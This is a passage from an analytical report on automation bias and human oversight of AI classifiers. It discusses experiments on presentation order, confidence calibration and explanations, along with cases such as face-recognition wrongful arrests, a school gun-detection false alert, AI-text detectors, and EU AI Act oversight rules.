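Other experiments conflict on whether people should judge a case before seeing the system's suggestion. In one that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw the suggestion before forming a view were significantly more likely to go along with a wrong one. In another, on medical diagnosis, showing the advice first improved accuracy overall but did more harm when the advice was wrong. Some doctors who judged first clung to their answer when the system disagreed, and some trusted the system too much later because it had agreed with them. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies with clinicians in *Factors influencing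 the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They found one that compared the two orders, and its results favoured showing the advice first.

These results are compatible if the best order depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that judging first leads people to reject 15 more of every 100 wrong outputs, but also 5 more of every 100 right ones. In a yes-or-no decision, judging first would then improve accuracy only if more than a quarter of the outputs were wrong. A good diagnostic model would be wrong much less often than that, so showing its advice first would be better. Judging first would be better for the voice software whose "angry" labels were wrong more than half the time in its vendor's example.

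Under a judge-first rule, the software could show nothing until the candidate had left and the interviewer had entered his rating, so the label could not prompt any of his questions. If he never changed his rating after seeing the label, the employer would have paid for software that had no effect. If he often changed it, the record of both ratings would at least show how much the software influenced him. The employer could also use the counting scheme of Schemmer and colleagues wherever a right answer existed.

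Forced pauses take less effort than writing down a judgement. They are based on the finding that time helps people move away from a number or label they have just seen. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, people who had little time for their final decision stayed closer to the system's advice, while people who had longer to study the case beforehand relied more on their own judgement. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task, where people resisted the advice even when hurried. A pause therefore seems most useful before the label appears, when the interviewer can go over what the candidate said. A one-minute pause per candidate adds only eight minutes to a day of eight interviews, but it doesn't ensure that the interviewer uses the time to think about the candidate.

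Kupfer and colleagues tested a simpler approach with dashboards for selecting job applicants, in a 2023 study covered by the same review. People who checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling them that the system could make errors led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. The lack of effect from stressing responsibility raises some doubt about the 2021 guidelines, which depend partly on operators being prepared to take personal responsibility for the outcome.

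### Correcting the operator's confidence in himself

People compare a system's confidence with their own, so an interviewer who misjudges his own ability will misuse even a perfectly calibrated score. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by calibrating people's confidence in themselves.

In all three studies, people read a short profile from census-type data and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The first study, with 94 participants, confirmed that the worse someone's confidence matched their accuracy, the more they over-relied on the system (a correlation of 0.34) and the more they under-relied on it (0.40). Showing people the system's confidence did not make them more accurate. They accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often.

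The second study compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own answers, without any advice from a system. It had 241 participants, 62 of them in a control group.

| Method | What participants did | Match between confidence and accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named features that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong | Better than control | More mental effort, and a process that felt more complex |
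| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer, with coins worth real money | No clear difference | Needs a stake, which many serious decisions rule out |
| Feedback | Made 20 extra judgements and learned the right answer and whether their confidence had fitted it | Better than control | An extra session, and cases with known answers |

All three methods also made people more accurate than the control group, but participants could not tell how well calibrated they were. The control group had the worst calibration, yet it rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the groups that had thought of the opposite or received feedback rated theirs.

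The third study tested the feedback method with advice from a system. Of the 117 participants, 57 went through the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone judged each profile, saw the system's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. The feedback group was more accurate before and after the advice, and it under-relied on the system less. Over-reliance, the error that matters most to a wrongly labelled candidate, was not measurably different between the groups.

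Even the fall in under-reliance may have little to do with better use of the advice. Ma and colleagues counted under-reliance without considering participants' first answers, so anyone who only got better at guessing incomes would also seem to under-rely less. The feedback group had practised on 20 more profiles and seen the answers. On a stricter measure that included only cases where the participant's first answer conflicted with the system's, the two groups did not differ clearly.

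When people in the feedback group disagreed with the system, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This helped when the system's confidence was a good guide and led to more errors when it was not. Calibration cannot prevent confidence from being misleading in some cases. Ma and colleagues selected 20 profiles for the first study to suit a well-calibrated model. The model was right on 9 of the 10 profiles where its confidence was high and 6 of the 10 where it was low. Its confidence was therefore misleading on 7 of the 20, namely the one high-confidence error and the six low-confidence correct answers.

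Feedback requires known correct answers, which an employer rarely has for anger, but thinking of the opposite can be done without them. An interviewer could be required to name an explanation other than anger for the candidate's frown, and most people would think of "she was working out the answer". However, nobody in these studies used that method alongside a system's advice, and Ma and colleagues consider it unsuitable for quick decisions.

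### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to show the operator why the software produced its output, so that the operator can reject the output when the reason is poor. For images, the explanation is often a heatmap that colours the areas that most influenced the result.

A large trial in *JAMA* made researchers doubt that adding explanations to the display works. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Without any model, clinicians were right 73% of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's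 *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy with the standard model | Accuracy with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 77.4% | 63.9% |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be biased against particular groups of patients, so they may not have known what to look for in an explanation.

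Later work has not changed the picture much. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, only 2 of which took place in working clinics. Thirteen of the 45 measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, which improved in 5, did not change in 6 and got worse in 2. In 3 studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The review also found cases in which explanations of wrong advice lowered trust, as they should, so the effects differ between designs in ways that an average would not show.

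Adding an explanation to a prediction that already helps may add little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

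Radiologists in one of the experiments that Romeo and Conti review seem to have used heatmaps as a shortcut, looking at the coloured areas and neglecting the rest. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the software was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. More detailed explanations do not reliably solve this problem, because complexity adds to the mental load, and very simple explanations have misled people too. The format of an explanation can also matter. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

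Radiologists can check a reasoning step against the scan, but the interviewer has less to check. If a heatmap showed him that the software labelled the candidate "angry" because of her brow, he could confirm that her brow was lowered, but not that she lowered it in anger. Having confirmed one part of the software's reasoning, he might also be more willing to believe the rest.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

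None of the experiments above tested the remaining four measures, which suit software that judges people. The evidence for them is indirect.

Software can abstain by showing a label only when the label's score passes a threshold. This removes the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the 20 profiles from the study by Ma and colleagues, hiding the ten low-scored answers would have removed four of the model's five errors, along with six correct answers. Whether this would help overall depends on how well people judge those ten profiles without the model.

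The remaining error would have been the high-confidence one, the kind that people in the puzzle experiment found hardest to resist. Abstention therefore keeps the errors that mislead people most. It may also make the remaining labels more persuasive, since an interviewer who knows that the software withholds low-confidence labels has a reason to believe the ones it shows.

If a clinic's software shows nothing for a patient it cannot classify, a busy nurse may assume the patient is well and make an omission error. The display should show that the software made no assessment. Staff then have to see those patients, which takes time.

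The threshold also has to apply to the right probability. In the earlier illustration, the chance that a candidate felt angry was at most 40% whatever the score, so an employer that showed the label only when that chance exceeded 50% would never show it to the interviewer.

### Describing what is visible

Software could report "lowered brow, downturned mouth" and leave out the word "angry". That description is a smaller claim, and the interviewer can check it by looking at the face. It also leaves the last and weakest step, inferring the feeling from the face, to the interviewer, who knows when he has just asked a difficult question.

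The closest evidence is a study cited by Jackson and colleagues, in which people agreed with an AI system more often when it gave instructions than when it gave the same kind of information neutrally. A description might therefore make people less likely to follow a wrong output, but it would also make them less likely to follow a right one. The dashboard study by Kupfer and colleagues also found that people checked less when the display condensed the data heavily, as the label "angry" condenses a face. However, the reduced checking in that study did not make decisions worse.

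The interviewer can already see the candidate's mouth, so the description gives him almost no new information. But it directs his attention to her expression, and he may decide for himself that she is angry. He would then regard the belief as his own and have no confidence score to doubt. A description would be more useful to someone who cannot see the face, such as a blind person who wants to know whether a friend is smiling.

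### Asking before the output appears

The software could also hide its label until the interviewer has asked the candidate how she is finding the questions and entered her answer. He would then hear "I was concentrating" before he saw "angry, 82%", so the label could not influence her answer. This applies the judge-first idea to evidence from the candidate. There is some reason to expect a benefit, because people in the experiments were more likely to go along with a wrong suggestion when they saw it first.

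Asking every employee takes more time. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, the software flags 380, so asking everyone instead of only those 380 requires 620 more conversations. Where people can speak freely, the company then finds 48 stressed employees whom the software missed. It also hears from 28 who say they are stressed but are not.

Asking employees first whether they are stressed leaves little for the software to add. Of the 200 stressed employees, 160 say they are stressed, as do 40 who are not. The software then flags 28 of the 40 who deny their stress, along with 228 people who deny it truthfully. Where employees are afraid to answer, only 60 of the 200 admit their stress, and the software flags 98 of the other 140. The software therefore identifies the most additional cases in companies where employees have the most reason to fear what it will be used for.

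### Showing no label

Hiding the label from the interviewer keeps him from following a wrong one, but he also loses the right ones. The *JAMA* figures give a rough idea of when that loss is worth accepting. Compared with working alone, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model's predictions and lost 11.3 from the biased model's, so they would have done better with no model if the predictions were biased in more than about one case in five. With explanations, they gained 4.4 points and lost 9.1, which would raise the limit to about one in three, although the effects behind the difference between the two limits may be due to chance.

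Some users may also do better without advice even when the software is good. Jackson and colleagues quote a study of skin cancer diagnosis which concluded that experts who are confident in their first diagnosis should ignore the software's support or not use it at all. An interviewer's confidence would be a poor reason to hide the label, since few interviewers ever learn whether they were right about a candidate's feelings. A better reason is that the label is weak evidence. If "angry, 90%" means a chance of about 8% that the candidate is angry, hiding it would make the employer miss very little anger and would spare the candidates with that score who are not angry.

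The measure requires no training, extra time or cooperation from the interviewer, but a manager has to be willing to give up software the company has paid for. It also leaves the interviewer to rely on his own reading of the interviewee's face, which may be just as wrong as the software's.

Hiding the result is more dangerous in a clinic that screens for depression, because some patients who deny their distress are at risk. The clinic could withhold the result from staff until a clinician has spoken to the patient, and then show it only if the patient has denied being unwell. The clinician would have to follow up many false alarms, but the result could no longer lead staff to disbelieve a patient who had asked for help.

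## What happens where operators already have such instructions

Police departments, schools and universities already tell staff to treat some classifiers' outputs as leads that a person must check. None of them also tells staff to accept what the person classified says, which is part of the safeguard. Their cases are still the closest thing to a real-world trial of the instruction to check outputs.

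### Face recognition in police investigations

A detective with a still from a security camera can have software compare it with a database of driving-licence or booking photographs. The software returns the most similar faces, usually with a score for each. The score measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person. If the culprit is not in the database, the top result is the stranger who looks most like him.

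*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, describes a Detroit case in which software linked a blurry picture of a shoplifter to an old licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report sent to the detectives stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, and that the match was only a lead and did not give them probable cause for an arrest. They put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked him, and police arrested him in January 2020. When they questioned him, he held the shoplifter's picture beside his face and told them it was not him. One detective concluded that the computer must have got it wrong, but Williams stayed in custody until that evening, about 30 hours in all.

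A Washington Post investigation of January 2025 found that 15 police departments in 12 states had ignored local standards and arrested people on a face match without other evidence (Fortune, 2025). In most cases, they had not gathered basic information such as alibis. According to the AI Incident Database, face recognition software misidentified Christopher Gatlin in Missouri after an assault in December 2020. He spent more than 16 months in jail, and the charges against him stood until March 2024.

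A warning can also get lost as information passes between people. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties group, describes the arrest of an Oklahoma woman for bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator told police in two counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as this woman and that she was already a suspect in a third county. The detectives compared photographs of her and the suspect and thought the two looked similar. They did not find out whether she had been near Maryland, although her social media posts carried location tags from Oklahoma.

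Comparing the photographs added very little evidence. The software had chosen her because she resembled the suspect, so a detective was likely to see a match whether or not she was guilty. A witness who picks the software's candidate from a line-up adds little for the same reason. A better check uses evidence that played no part in the search, such as where the person was that day. A suspect's bare denial is as weak as a student's denial of cheating, but police can investigate a claim such as "I was in Oklahoma".

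These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) relays the Post's warning that there have probably been many more wrongful arrests than the eight it knew of, since most police forces can use the software without telling anyone. Biometric Update reports that the Post also obtained records from more than 1,000 investigations. Dividing eight by 1,000 would not give an error rate, because nobody has established how many of those investigations pursued the wrong person. Police also routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, so some may never have learned there was a match to contest.

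Better counts exist for live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist and officers decide whether to stop them. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts and 962 arrests from scans of more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. These are the force's own figures. Officers had set up the cameras for this purpose, which makes the task easier than a search from one blurry still. The figures are also much better evidence about the software than about the officers, who had only ten false alerts to catch.

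Detroit has since changed its procedures as well as its warnings. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly followed one. It also promised training and an audit of its cases since 2017. The line-up rule is the most useful part because it stops detectives from treating the same resemblance as two separate pieces of evidence.

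### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches school camera footage for objects that look like firearms, flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

Under the county's procedure, trained staff in the school district's safety department validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts go to the police for a response, according to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. Other administrators receive the notifications "for awareness purposes". The timeline below combines the district's account, reported by the Baltimore news outlet The Banner, with details of the students' later legal complaint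 from International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert reaches the district after Omnilert's own monitoring staff have approved the image |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who contacts the local precinct |
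| 7:21 pm | Police send officers |
| 7:23 pm | Officers arrive |

At least six police cars came. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that someone who zoomed in on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, states that her message to the school's police officer acknowledged that the object "might not" be a weapon. She passed the alert on even though she treated the output as uncertain, which is how the safeguard is meant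 to make users treat it.

According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence score of 90%, though it is unclear whether the principal saw it. The Banner reports that the district had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Unless high-scoring alerts were far more likely than the rest to involve a real threat, the score would not have helped her judge how likely a threat was. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes 99% of the alerts as false positives. The Banner's claim is narrower, because an alert that requires no call to the police can still be correct, such as when the software detects a gun on a police officer's belt.

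Accounts conflict on whether the principal was trained on Omnilert. UA.News reports that she was not. District officials told the Inspector General that all principals had attended a session before the system went live, but could not produce attendance records.

When an officer showed Allen the picture, he replied that it looked like a bag of crisps. Armed police could hardly have relied on his word before searching him, but they didn't need to, because three officials had already examined the footage. Ten of the alert's fifteen recipients worked for the police department. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the students' lawyers also allege that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. One officer reportedly told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best", but his doubts had not prevented them from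 being handcuffed.

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app so that they all see alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that November. The students sued in November 2026. They want the court to bar the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page on the case. The court has not yet ruled on their allegations.

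### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities use software to estimate whether a student had a machine write an essay. One widely used detector, from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin, displays the percentage of the text that the software attributes to AI. A lecturer could easily mistake this figure for the probability that the student cheated. A lecturer who read "82%" that way would be following the safeguard's first instruction but misinterpreting the figure. Turnitin advises against using the result as the sole basis for action against a student.

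Staff at Australian Catholic University used an AI detector that came with this advice. In October 2025, ABC News in Australia reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university disputed the total but acknowledged that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating. Students who denied using AI had to hand over handwritten notes and browsing histories as evidence. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

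The quarter of cases that were dismissed is a share of a known total, but it is not the detector's error rate. Investigators may have dismissed cases against some students who had cheated, for lack of proof, and upheld cases against some innocent students who had kept no notes. A lecturer can learn much more from dated drafts or a conversation about the essay's argument than from a denial, although a student with no drafts may have worked without saving any.

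Even a small error rate produces many accusations when a university checks every essay. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that the company's claimed false-positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. The rate can also be far higher for some students. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran 91 human-written essays from an English-language test through seven detectors, which on average attributed 61% of them to AI.

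### Working conditions that experiments leave out

In most of the experiments on training, people met the aid's errors within a single session. At work, the errors an operator has to catch may be much rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for a tool among other objects missed 7% of tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An interviewer whose software was nearly always right would be looking for similarly rare errors.

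Correct alerts were rare at Kenwood. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. Spread evenly over the 165 schools that Matthews (2026) mentions in Newsweek, that is about 13 per principal in a 180-day school year. If fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, a principal would wait more than seven years on average for one that did. The safety department sees all 12 every day, so it gets far more practice. There is little reason to send a principal an alert before the department has judged it, and doing so invites a second, less expert decision.

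A principal who ignores an alert before a shooting would have to live with the consequences, but she risks almost nothing by calling the police. Omnilert makes the same comparison in its statement on the lawsuit, calling a missed real gun "the worst possible outcome". By the formula used earlier for stressed employees, acting on a 1% chance makes sense only if a missed threat is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true if acting means taking a second look at the footage, but much harder to defend if it means sending armed officers towards four teenagers, especially after someone has already taken that second look.

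Employers can also directly penalise staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who strayed from the target risked discipline. Training on automation bias would do little to help employees in that position.

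Sharing a check among several people can weaken it. Omnilert's reviewer could pass on a doubtful image knowing that the district would look again. The principal could expect the police to verify the report, and the police could assume that the principal had good reason to call. Each of the ten police recipients could also assume that someone else would tell the precinct about the cancellation. The groups watching for flashes in Skitka's report had the same problem. The people at Kenwood also had different information, because the principal was acting on the alert and the safety department on its own review.

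Workload also matters. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), reviewing automation complacency in healthcare, argue that companies market software to support clinicians' decisions, but clinicians under pressure to be productive use it to replace those decisions. Adding more checks may not help, because tired staff may approve results without examining them. The review suggests improving working conditions or reducing mental demands instead of trying to remove the bias. For the interviewer, this might mean seeing six candidates a day instead of eight.

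He would also have to learn from his mistakes, and the workplace cases show that mistakes can take a long time to discover. The charges against Gatlin were dropped more than three years after the assault. The principal at Kenwood learned of her error within the hour, but only because police had searched the students. Clinicians may not notice that software has misled them even when the evidence exists. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of clinicians' errors with AI assistance were associated with its misleading influence, yet all the clinicians denied in interviews that it had misled them.

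### EU rules after the 2026 Omnibus

European Union law makes parts of the safeguard compulsory and, in two settings, bans the software instead. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's 2024 AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The provisions below follow the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

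Article 5 prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, treat recruitment as part of the workplace. An employer in the EU therefore could not lawfully show the interviewer "angry, 82%" based on the candidate's face, however well it had trained the interviewer. Under the guidelines, the exception is also narrow and does not cover general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. That would rule out the software in the earlier example of 1,000 employees if it analysed their faces or voices.

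The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, which comes from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, so the ban probably wouldn't apply to a language model that reads only the interview transcript. The employer would still have to follow the rules for high-risk systems, which include software for evaluating job candidates, permitted uses of emotion recognition, and software that monitors students for cheating during tests. It is less clear whether those rules cover a detector that a lecturer runs on homework.

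Article 14 names automation bias. Developers of high-risk systems must supply them so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on outputs, interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse them. This is close to the safeguard's instruction to read an output as uncertain, but the article contains no instruction to defer to the person classified. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias but sets no limit on how often they may follow wrong outputs, and awareness did not stop Skitka's students from following wrong instructions.

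Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A course alone cannot provide authority or support. An interviewer who is not allowed to depart from the software's ranking lacks authority, and one with no time to ask a follow-up question arguably lacks support.

The strictest checking rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose one checker would accept 30% of false matches. Two checkers would both accept only 9% if their errors were independent. But suppose half of the false matches were close lookalikes, and each checker independently accepted 60% of those and none of the others. Both would then accept 18%, so the second checker would remove fewer errors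 than people might expect from the rule. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities where two checks are deemed disproportionate, although wrongful arrest is among the worst consequences of a false match.

When police search recorded images for a face, Article 26 also bars them from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output. They must document each use in the case file and report on their use every year. Those records could eventually supply some of the missing denominators. The ban on relying "solely" on an output is weaker, though, if a detective's glance at the same two photographs counts as further evidence.

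The Omnibus loosened the training rule in Article 4. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Act prescribes no standard course or certificate. The guide recommends that organisations keep records of their training and evaluate it regularly. An employer could comply by giving an introductory talk that did not cover the errors its own software makes.

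| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the looser wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses such as recruitment, exam monitoring and emotion recognition (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

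High-risk systems already on the market when these duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private clinic that installs emotion recognition in 2027 and leaves it unchanged might therefore never have to meet the oversight rules.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

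Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, although the policies expect them to. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool and lets officials and vendors shift blame to the person overseeing it.

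After the armed search, Baltimore County officials and Omnilert both defended the software by pointing to human review as the safeguard, though days earlier that review had failed to stop six police cars from being sent. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, the superintendent told reporters that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for humans to assess. Omnilert likewise maintained that its system had "operated as designed".

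But the reviewers in the safety department got it right within two minutes. If the county gets 12 false alerts a day, as the students' lawyer claims, staff must be stopping nearly all of them before police respond. People also catch some errors in experiments. More than half of the students with an aid did so in the capsule study by Manzey and colleagues. Removing the human check while keeping the software would have made things worse in both settings.

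Green's argument still holds, because this reply makes a different comparison. Software with a reviewer is usually better than the same software without one, but a school board deciding whether to buy a gun detector has to compare the software and its reviewers with having no detector, which would produce no false alerts and no warnings. A reviewer's ability to cancel false alerts does not show that the true ones justify the purchase. Even with the software, a warning is not certain. The same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

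Green argues that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the use and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and that the public should be able to review and reject the proposal. The AI Act takes a comparable approach to emotion recognition at work, which it bans instead of relying on the interviewer. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems, which remain legal, to declare how accurate those systems are, but neither it nor Article 14 requires anyone to publish how often the people overseeing them notice errors.
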